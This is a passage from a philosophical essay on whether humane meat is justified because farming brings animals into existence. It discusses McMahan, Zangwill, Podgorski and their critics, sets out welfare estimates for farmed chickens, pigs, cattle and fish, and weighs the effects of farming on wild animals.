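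In the farmer's case, it would have to come from pigs not yet bred, which takes us back to the replacement version. The farmer's reason is also weaker than the fosterer's, because the shelter's cats will die if nobody takes them in, whereas pigs that nobody breeds lose nothing.

### Who has to look after the pig

There is also the practical question of what to do with a pig the farmer doesn't kill. Most farm animals would fare badly in the wild, and a painless death is better than starvation. McMahan answers that anyone who creates a dependent creature takes on a duty to care for it, so a farmer who can't arrange that care should not breed the animal.

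Without some such duty, it is hard to argue that slaughter does an animal much harm. According to the standard philosophical account, death is bad for someone to the extent that it deprives them of good life they would otherwise have had. Solis, in *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?*, applies this account to Annie, a cow killed this morning after a pleasant life on a typical humane farm. Her owners couldn't afford to keep her into old age and didn't want to, and sanctuaries are scarce. If she hadn't died this morning, it would most likely have been because the slaughterhouse was running late or because she had escaped, and neither would have given her many good years. On the standard account, then, her death did her little harm. Solis finds this hard to believe and suggests revising the account.

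Mund illustrates the mistake with an angry man who will stab you tomorrow unless he slaps you today. The slap is better for you than the stabbing, but it is still wrong, because he could refrain from both. Similarly, a farmer who ought to look after Annie can't justify killing her by saying he would otherwise neglect her.

Mund thinks the duty of care has limits. Farmers need not ruin their own health or leave a sick child untreated to keep their animals alive. But they should be willing to give up luxuries such as yearly holidays and a second car, and if a sanctuary will take an animal for a nominal fee, they should pay it. He thinks humane killing is permissible if the farmers can't provide care, nobody else will, and the animals would otherwise suffer.

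This exception could be very large, since a farm that breeds thousands of animals could never afford to keep them all. McMahan's version of the duty deals with this by saying that the farmer acts wrongly earlier, when he breeds animals he can't support. But if an animal's life is good and it could not have existed on better terms, it is hard to see how the farmer wronged it by breeding it.

### Animals that die young by design

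McMahan faces the same difficulty in his own example. He imagines animals genetically engineered to die painlessly, in good health, at the age when their meat tastes best. Farmers would give them contented lives and collect their bodies, and nobody would kill them. No animal would lose any years of life, because an animal with those genes could not have lived longer.

Creating people who were certain to die at fifty with healthy organs seems wrong, but McMahan has trouble saying why. Having such a child doesn't seem to violate its rights, since a couple who could only have children with a fatal condition of this kind would do no wrong by having one. Perhaps it would be better to create people who live longer, but they would add to the crowding without relieving the organ shortage. Creating a group with shorter lives than everyone else would add inequality, but McMahan doubts that this inequality,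 which is not worse for anyone, is bad enough to explain the wrong. It is also unclear whether the scheme uses people merely as a means, because doctors could ask them for consent at fifty and rely on enough people agreeing.

McMahan finds one difference between the human and animal cases. If a mutation made some people die at fifty, we would want to screen for it and eliminate it. If a similar mutation appeared in a farm animal, many people would see no more reason to remove it than to make short-lived species live as long as others. McMahan isn't sure we should trust this intuition. He concludes that it is hard to see what would be wrong with breeding such animals, though the human parallel leaves him with some doubt.

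Višak has replied that the common view, that breeding animals to drop dead at a certain age wrongs them as much as killing them at that age, is even harder to justify than McMahan supposed. Defending it would require a plausible theory of population ethics, which nobody has yet supplied, and an account of welfare that could deal with differences in lifespan between species and breeds. For instance, breeding hamsters instead of tortoises doesn't seem to wrong the hamsters, so someone who objects to breeding short-lived pigs has to explain why that case is different.

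I think the strongest objection to humane meat is therefore to the act of killing. Someone who also objects to the animal's short life in itself has much more to justify.

### Zangwill's duty to eat animals

Zangwill thinks McMahan is wrong to treat an animal's origins as irrelevant once it exists. In his 2021 article, he argues that we have a duty to eat animals that have had good lives. He bases this duty on history rather than on creating as many happy animals as possible. For thousands of years, people have fed, protected and eaten sheep, cattle and chickens, and both sides have gained. Zangwill compares the duty to what we owe our parents in old age for what they did for us, though he concedes that the cases differ because we don't usually eat our parents. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, and it weakens for any one person if enough others are eating meat.

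Zangwill imagines an animal that gains reason and speech for an hour and pleads for its life. He would tell it that it is a free rider, because it has enjoyed a life it owes to the practice of eating meat but refuses to be killed in return. He sees its situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. The animal could live out its life while other animals get no life at all, or all of them could have shortened lives. He thinks it should accept the shortened life, as people should pay their taxes.

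The comparison with taxes fails because when everybody evades tax, the evaders end up with worse roads and hospitals. If people spared every pig now alive and looked after them all, each of those pigs would be better off. Only pigs that were never bred would miss out. The talking animal is more like an heir whose family expects the estate to go to the next generation. Perhaps the heir has some obligation to pass it on, but an obligation to die for heirs not yet conceived would need a much stronger argument.

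Zangwill gives two reasons why his argument doesn't justify eating people. He believes that the ability to reflect on their own thoughts and change them gives humans special rights, and he includes many severely disabled people among those who have this ability. He also says that no group of people actually depends on being eaten for its existence, whereas farm animals do.

Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, replies that many people with lives worth living owe their existence to slavery or dictatorship, but that this gives nobody a duty to continue those institutions. Kappes also accuses Zangwill of trolling, though the paper's objections don't depend on that. Kappes objects that Zangwill considers the pain of slaughter but neglects the loss of life itself. People could also continue a long and mutually beneficial relationship with animals by keeping them as companions, or by keeping hens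 for eggs and sheep for wool without slaughtering them. Using Zangwill's estimate of how much meat comes from animals with good lives, Kappes calculates that one extra pet, such as a rabbit, for every fourth person would provide about as many good lives, though cats fed on meat would not help much.

Kappes also asks why we should describe the practice we inherit as eating animals, when we could equally describe it as living with them to our mutual benefit. Zangwill needs the narrower description to derive a duty to eat meat. But if duties pass down from a broad practice to the narrower ones within it, then a duty to end the meat industry, most of which Zangwill does not defend, would also require ending its humane part. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because anyone who argues from history has to explain which history counts.

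Adrian Kreutz replied to Zangwill in the *Journal of Animal Ethics* in 2022 and in a blog post. *No, We Don't Owe It To The Animals to Eat Them* partly misreads Zangwill as wanting to maximise the amount of life. But Kreutz asks a good question about an animal bred for meat that escapes slaughter and dies of old age. If we owed it to the animal to eat it, we have failed it, yet it is hard to say what it has lost. An unsigned comment under the post, evidently by Zangwill since it refers to "my Aeon piece", does not answer the objections. The commenter declines to debate on the ground that Kreutz had called for *Aeon* to reconsider publishing the essay.

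In the most recent reply, *Comer carne no es un deber moral*, Solís-Peña (2026) argues that mutual benefit does not create a duty. He describes a man who can't afford a gym and goes running each morning with a busy friend's dog. Both friends benefit, but when the man gets a better job and joins a gym, he does nothing wrong by giving up the runs. Zangwill could answer that a few months of jogging is not comparable to thousands of years of dependence. Solís-Peña's other example, bullfighting, would be harder to answer. Its defenders say that fighting bulls live well until the day of the fight and would disappear if bullfighting ended. Even if both claims are true, few people would conclude that we have a duty to hold bullfights.

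### The diner's defence

All these arguments concern someone who kills an animal or has it killed. Most people who eat meat only buy it, and Podgorski argues in *The Diner's Defence* that this makes a moral difference. He concedes nearly every claim a vegetarian could make, including that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death is as bad for them as for us.

He also rejects the excuse that one purchase makes no difference. If one chicken sale in ten thousand prompts producers to raise another ten thousand birds, each sale adds one bird on average. But he bases his defence on the fact that these sales bring new birds into existence.

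Suppose someone's purchase of pork leads a farmer to breed a pig called Dickey, whose life is worth living despite a cramped cage and an early death. Dickey has a complaint against the farmer, who could have bred him and then treated him better. The buyer didn't have that option. If the buyer had chosen beans, Dickey would never have lived, so he has no complaint against the buyer.

Podgorski tests the principle with a human case. You are about to buy chocolate when an infallible oracle tells you that, through a strange chain of events, your purchase will cause a boy named Theodore to be born. His parents will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski thinks you may buy the chocolate. If Theodore were going to exist anyway and your purchase would only add to the abuse, buying it would clearly be wrong, so your distance from the harm can't be what makes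 the first purchase permissible.

The defence would permit meat from any animal whose life was worth living, even if its treatment was seriously wrong. That is a lower standard than benign carnivorism sets, though Podgorski thinks many factory-farmed animals fall below it. The defence doesn't cover hunted animals, which would have existed anyway. It also depends on how farms respond to demand. Podgorski argues that demand rarely affects animals that are already alive, because their lives are short and follow a fixed schedule. Breeding animals may be an exception, since a living sow could have to produce more litters when demand rises.

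Another difficulty is that the defence seems to allow a diner to buy steak from cattle whose lives were barely worth living, even when the shop also sells steak from cattle with good lives. Each purchase would bring different cattle into existence, so neither group could complain. Parfit's example of a woman who should wait to conceive, because she would then have a different child with a better life, suggests that we ought to choose the better lives. Podgorski replies that buying one steak doesn't prevent anyone from buying the other, and that the diner, unlike the mother, isn't trying to create anybody. He admits that the question is unsettled, and that anyone who disagrees with him should buy only the most humane meat available.

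He also leaves open whether buying meat is wrong for reasons other than harm, such as being complicit in what the farmer does or rewarding it, though he thinks such reasons are generally weaker. I doubt they are weak here, because the pork buyer pays for the killing of pigs, whereas the chocolate buyer doesn't pay for the abuse of Theodore.

McMahan's organ scheme is a closer comparison. Suppose a patient orders a donor from a clinic, which creates a person, gives him fifty good years and then kills him for his organs. The patient could not have given this person a longer life, so by Podgorski's principle the donor has no complaint against the patient, only against the clinic. Most people would think the patient had done something terrible. If they are right, either the principle is false or complicity in harm can be as serious as causing it.

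Mund agrees with Podgorski that buyers might not wrong the animals their purchases bring into existence, even though the people who slaughter those animals usually do. But he also thinks that when a breeder breeds a pet to fill an order, the buyer has helped to create the animal and takes on a duty to care for it. A customer who pays a farmer in advance to raise a particular pig seems to be in the same position.

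## What the argument supports on real farms

Like every other version of the larder argument, the diner's defence covers only animals whose lives are worth living. To tell whether a modern farm animal has such a life, we need to know how much pain and pleasure its life contains, and how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. Researchers have made progress in measuring the pain, but how much pleasure would make up for it is still mostly guesswork. For many animals, whether their lives count as worth living depends on that guess.

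### Chickens and shrimp

The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, sorts pain into four grades (annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating) and estimates how long an animal spends in each. Disabling pain is bad enough to prevent all enjoyment. A broiler, a chicken raised for meat, lives about six weeks on a conventional farm and spends about 50 hours in disabling pain. On reformed farms, where the birds grow more slowly, they spend about 17 hours in such pain. A 2025 paper in *Nature Food* used the same method to estimate the cost of such improvements. According to ZME Science's *It costs less than a hundredth of a cent to stop an hour of chicken pain*, about one extra dollar per kilogram of meat would spare each bird at least 15 to 100 hours of intense pain.

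In *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* (2024), Vasco Grilo converts hours of pain into a single score, where 1 is the happiest life practically possible and 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad. He counts eight hours a day as neutral and the rest as pleasant unless the animal is in hurtful pain or worse. This assumption favours farming, because it counts a hen that is bored but otherwise well as enjoying herself. He then subtracts the pain, using first his own weights and then a set based on guesses by Laura Duffy, formerly of the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

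| Animal | Score with Grilo's weights | Score with Duffy's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hen in a conventional cage | −0.91 | −0.20 |
| Hen in a cage-free aviary | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Broiler, conventional farm | −1.29 | −0.24 |
| Broiler, reformed farm | +0.004 | −0.02 |
| Farmed shrimp, killed in ice slurry | −4.40 | +0.04 |

Caged hens and conventional broilers score below zero on both Grilo's and Duffy's weights. Cage-free hens and reformed broilers score so close to zero that the results are weak evidence either way. The shrimp have terrible lives on Grilo's weights and slightly good ones on Duffy's, mainly because Grilo gives excruciating pain far more weight. One minute of it cancels 69 days of healthy life on Grilo's weights, which is longer than a broiler lives, but less than two hours on Duffy's.

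Zangwill thinks it would be a "strange fetishization" of an animal's last moments to let pain at slaughter cancel the good in its life, but whether he is right depends on how heavily pain is weighted. With Duffy's weights he is right about any fairly quick death, but with Grilo's a botched slaughter could outweigh all the good in the animal's life. Neither set of weights comes from an experiment, and Grilo had recently cut his weight for disabling pain by 90%.

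Other people who know farms well disagree about broilers. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood scores their welfare at +3, meaning their lives are worth living, and that of their parents, the breeding birds, at −4. Since there is only one breeder for every 144 broilers, he concludes that eating chicken increases animal welfare.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any exchange rate between an animal's pleasure and its suffering. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) describes Belshaw's argument that an animal's life is too loosely connected over time for its pleasures to compensate for its moments of intense suffering. Višak replies that pleasure should compensate animals for suffering just as it does us, because its value doesn't depend only on how connected a life is. Her reply seems right, but defenders of the larder argument can't easily ignore Belshaw, because they often appeal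 to the same loose connection to explain why killing a pig is less bad than killing a child. They need to explain why it makes the pig's lost future matter less but doesn't also stop good days from making up for bad ones.

### Pigs, cattle and fish

There is good evidence about which pig farms are better for the animals, but not about which are good enough. In *Advancing the quantitative characterization of farm animal welfare*, Bartlett, Balmford and colleagues (2023) used data from 74 British pig-farming systems to score their welfare in many different ways. Woodland and organic systems typically did better than farms with no label under every scoring method. But the team says that where to draw the line between poor and good welfare will always be partly subjective. The results give shoppers a reason to prefer woodland pork, but they don't show whether woodland pigs have lives worth living.

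Grilo only guesses about pigs and cattle. He thinks pigs have bad lives under his own weights, but that their lives could be good or bad under Duffy's. He is unsure about most cattle but thinks grass-fed cattle have good lives under both sets of weights. He estimated that separating dairy cows from their calves would lower the score by less than 0.01, assuming that mother and calf each suffer three hours of disabling pain a year and leaving aside any lasting effects.

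An estimate for pork also has to include the sows that produce the piglets. The United States had about 5.4 million breeding sows in 2016, out of 50 million pigs. Grilo calculates that if ordinary pigs have bad lives and the sows' conditions are two and a half times as bad, including the sows makes the total 30 percent worse.

Far less is known about farmed fish, and Grilo's work on shrimp can't be applied to salmon or carp. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* cites a midpoint estimate of 77 billion farmed fish killed each year, about as many as chickens, and another estimate almost twice as high. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, classifies virtually all US fish farms as factory farms but notes that data on their conditions are limited.

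### Zangwill's five percent

Zangwill estimates that animals with good lives supply at least around 5 percent of the world's meat, though he says reliable information is hard to get. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* confirms that no regularly updated source exists.

The Sentience Institute estimates that 99 percent of US farmed animals live on factory farms, based on the 2022 farm census and the Environmental Protection Agency's definitions of large confinement operations. The share is 74.9 percent for cattle, 98.6 percent for pigs, 98.3 percent for laying hens and over 99.9 percent for broilers. Green Queen, a food-industry news site, reports that the institute's worldwide estimate is 74 percent of farmed land animals, or 94 percent when farmed fish are included.

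About a quarter of the world's farmed land animals live outside factory farms, well above Zangwill's 5 percent. But life on a small farm isn't always good, and a backyard hen can be hungry, sick or full of parasites. It also matters whether the 5 percent refers to meat or to animals. Zangwill's favourite example is New Zealand's sheep, but sheep, goats and cattle together make up less than 2 percent of the land animals killed each year, according to the slaughter figures in Green Queen, because chickens outnumber everything else. Even if all those grazing animals lived well, they would be less than 5 percent of animals, though much more than 5 percent by weight.

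His estimate is therefore believable as a share of meat but doubtful as a share of animals. Even if it is right, it supports less meat-eating than the "awful lot" he says it justifies. If people ate only this meat, they would have to give up 95% of the meat they eat now, unless farmers produced more of this kind.

Singer refuses to extend the argument to factory farms, which rules out most of the meat on sale. But Grilo thinks chickens' lives could become good within a few decades in countries with strong welfare reforms, so a campaign to shrink the industry now might prevent good lives later. That should worry only someone who thinks we have a reason to create happy animals.

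### What lives on the land instead

One of Matheny and Chan's main objections in 2005 was that farming displaces wild animals, since land that doesn't grow pig feed is seldom empty. They also argued that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living. For the sake of argument, though, they supposed that farmed and wild animals all have good lives, and compared the years of life each kind of farming adds with the years it removes.

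Brian Tomasik summarises the result in Reducing Suffering's *Vegetarianism and wild animals*. If the only wild animals we count are birds and mammals, farming cattle and pigs removes more years of life than it adds, while farming chickens adds more than it removes. So the argument for creating life works best for chickens, which have some of the worst lives on any farm. If we also count reptiles, amphibians and other cold-blooded vertebrates, the argument fails for chickens too, because these animals outnumber the chickens that replace them.

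Later land-use data strengthen the case against beef. Eshel and colleagues (2014) found that American beef needs 28 times as much land per calorie as the average of dairy, poultry, pork and eggs, whose land needs differ by no more than a factor of about two. Since pork and chicken need roughly similar amounts of land, the contrast between them in Matheny and Chan's count must come largely from the size of the animals, because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one pig.

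How much wildlife a farm displaces also depends on what was there before. Cultivated land produces about 650 grams of plant carbon per square metre each year, compared with about 1,250 in temperate forest and 2,000 in tropical rainforest. Clearing forest for feed therefore leaves much less for wild animals to eat. Ploughing up temperate grassland makes less difference, because that grassland is about as productive as cropland.

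### If wild animals have bad lives

The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in 2013 that displacement counts against meat only if wild animals' lives are good on balance. Many animals produce huge numbers of young, most of which die almost at once, and some animal advocates conclude that there is more suffering than happiness in nature. If they are right, clearing wild habitat to grow feed counts in favour of meat. Shulman was criticising advocates who believed this and also promoted veganism as a cheap way to reduce animal suffering. He took no side on whether wild lives are good, and noted that even a short-lived animal spends most of its life not dying.

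Shulman thought this would revive the logic of the larder, but it would be a very different argument from Stephen's, because it doesn't claim that eating pigs benefits pigs. The benefit would lie in preventing wild animals from coming into existence, so it would count in favour of a farm even if the pigs there were miserable, and equally in favour of a car park.

Counting insects makes the total highly uncertain. Tomasik estimates that the land needed to feed one chicken would hold about 3,000 insects for a year. If growing the feed changes their numbers by 5 percent, which is only an assumption, raising each chicken creates or prevents around 300 insect lives. A cruder estimate, based on the world's total insect population, gives about 10,000. Tomasik doesn't know whether these lives are created or prevented.

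He then considers how to weigh an insect against a chicken, which has roughly 2,500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly. If moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, 300 insects matter about an eighth as much as one chicken, and 10,000 insects matter as much as four chickens. If it is proportional to the square root of that number, a chicken counts for only 50 insects, so 300 insects matter as much as 6 chickens and 10,000 as much as 200. The effect on insects could therefore be trivial compared with the chicken's own life or far outweigh it, and it could be positive or negative. Anyone who thinks insects feel nothing can ignore this effect, and the farm animals then matter much more.

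Tomasik, who cares above all about reducing suffering, still advises people to avoid chicken, eggs, pork and farmed fish, because the suffering on the farm is certain while the other effects are uncertain. For people who insist on eating meat, he recommends grass-fed or rainforest beef because it probably reduces the number of wild animals. Matheny and Chan counted that reduction as a harm.

### More life from the same land

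Matheny and Chan's remaining claim is that the resources used to produce animal products could support many more animals if we used them in other ways. Singer similarly argues that if the aim is to create happy lives, the land should go to vast numbers of small animals or to a larger human population living on plants, though people who use the larder argument to defend eating meat don't seem to want either outcome.

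Animals that don't compete with people for crops are an exception. Van Zanten and colleagues calculate that livestock fed only on grass and leftovers could supply 9 to 23 grams of protein per person per day, out of the 50 to 60 grams we need. Giving up these animals would not free any grain for people, though it might free pasture for wild animals.

The point about numbers doesn't affect the duty Zangwill argues for, which rests on history. But he also says that if most people became vegetarians, it would be the greatest disaster for animals since the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. That claim is about animals in general, so if the farm animals that would disappear count towards the disaster, the wild animals that would replace them have to count against it.

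Premise 1, that the animals exist only because people want to eat them or their products, holds for all the farms in the table below. The last column covers the further claim the replacement version needs to recommend farming as a way of increasing the amount of good life. That column counts only birds and mammals and assumes that wild lives are good. Without those limits, every entry would be "unknown".

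| Kind of farming | Are the animals' lives worth living? | Does it add more life than it displaces? |
|---|---|---|
| Caged hens | Fails | Probably holds |
| Cage-free hens | Unknown, close to the line | Probably holds |
| Conventional broilers | Probably fails, though Norwood disagrees | Holds |
| Slower-growing broilers | Unknown, close to the line | Probably holds |
| Indoor pigs | Unknown, may well fail | Fails |
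| Woodland and organic pigs | Unknown, but better than most indoor pigs | Probably fails |
| Grain-fed beef cattle | Unknown | Fails |
| Grass-fed cattle | Probably holds | Unknown, depends on what the pasture replaced |
| Farmed fish | Unknown | Unknown |
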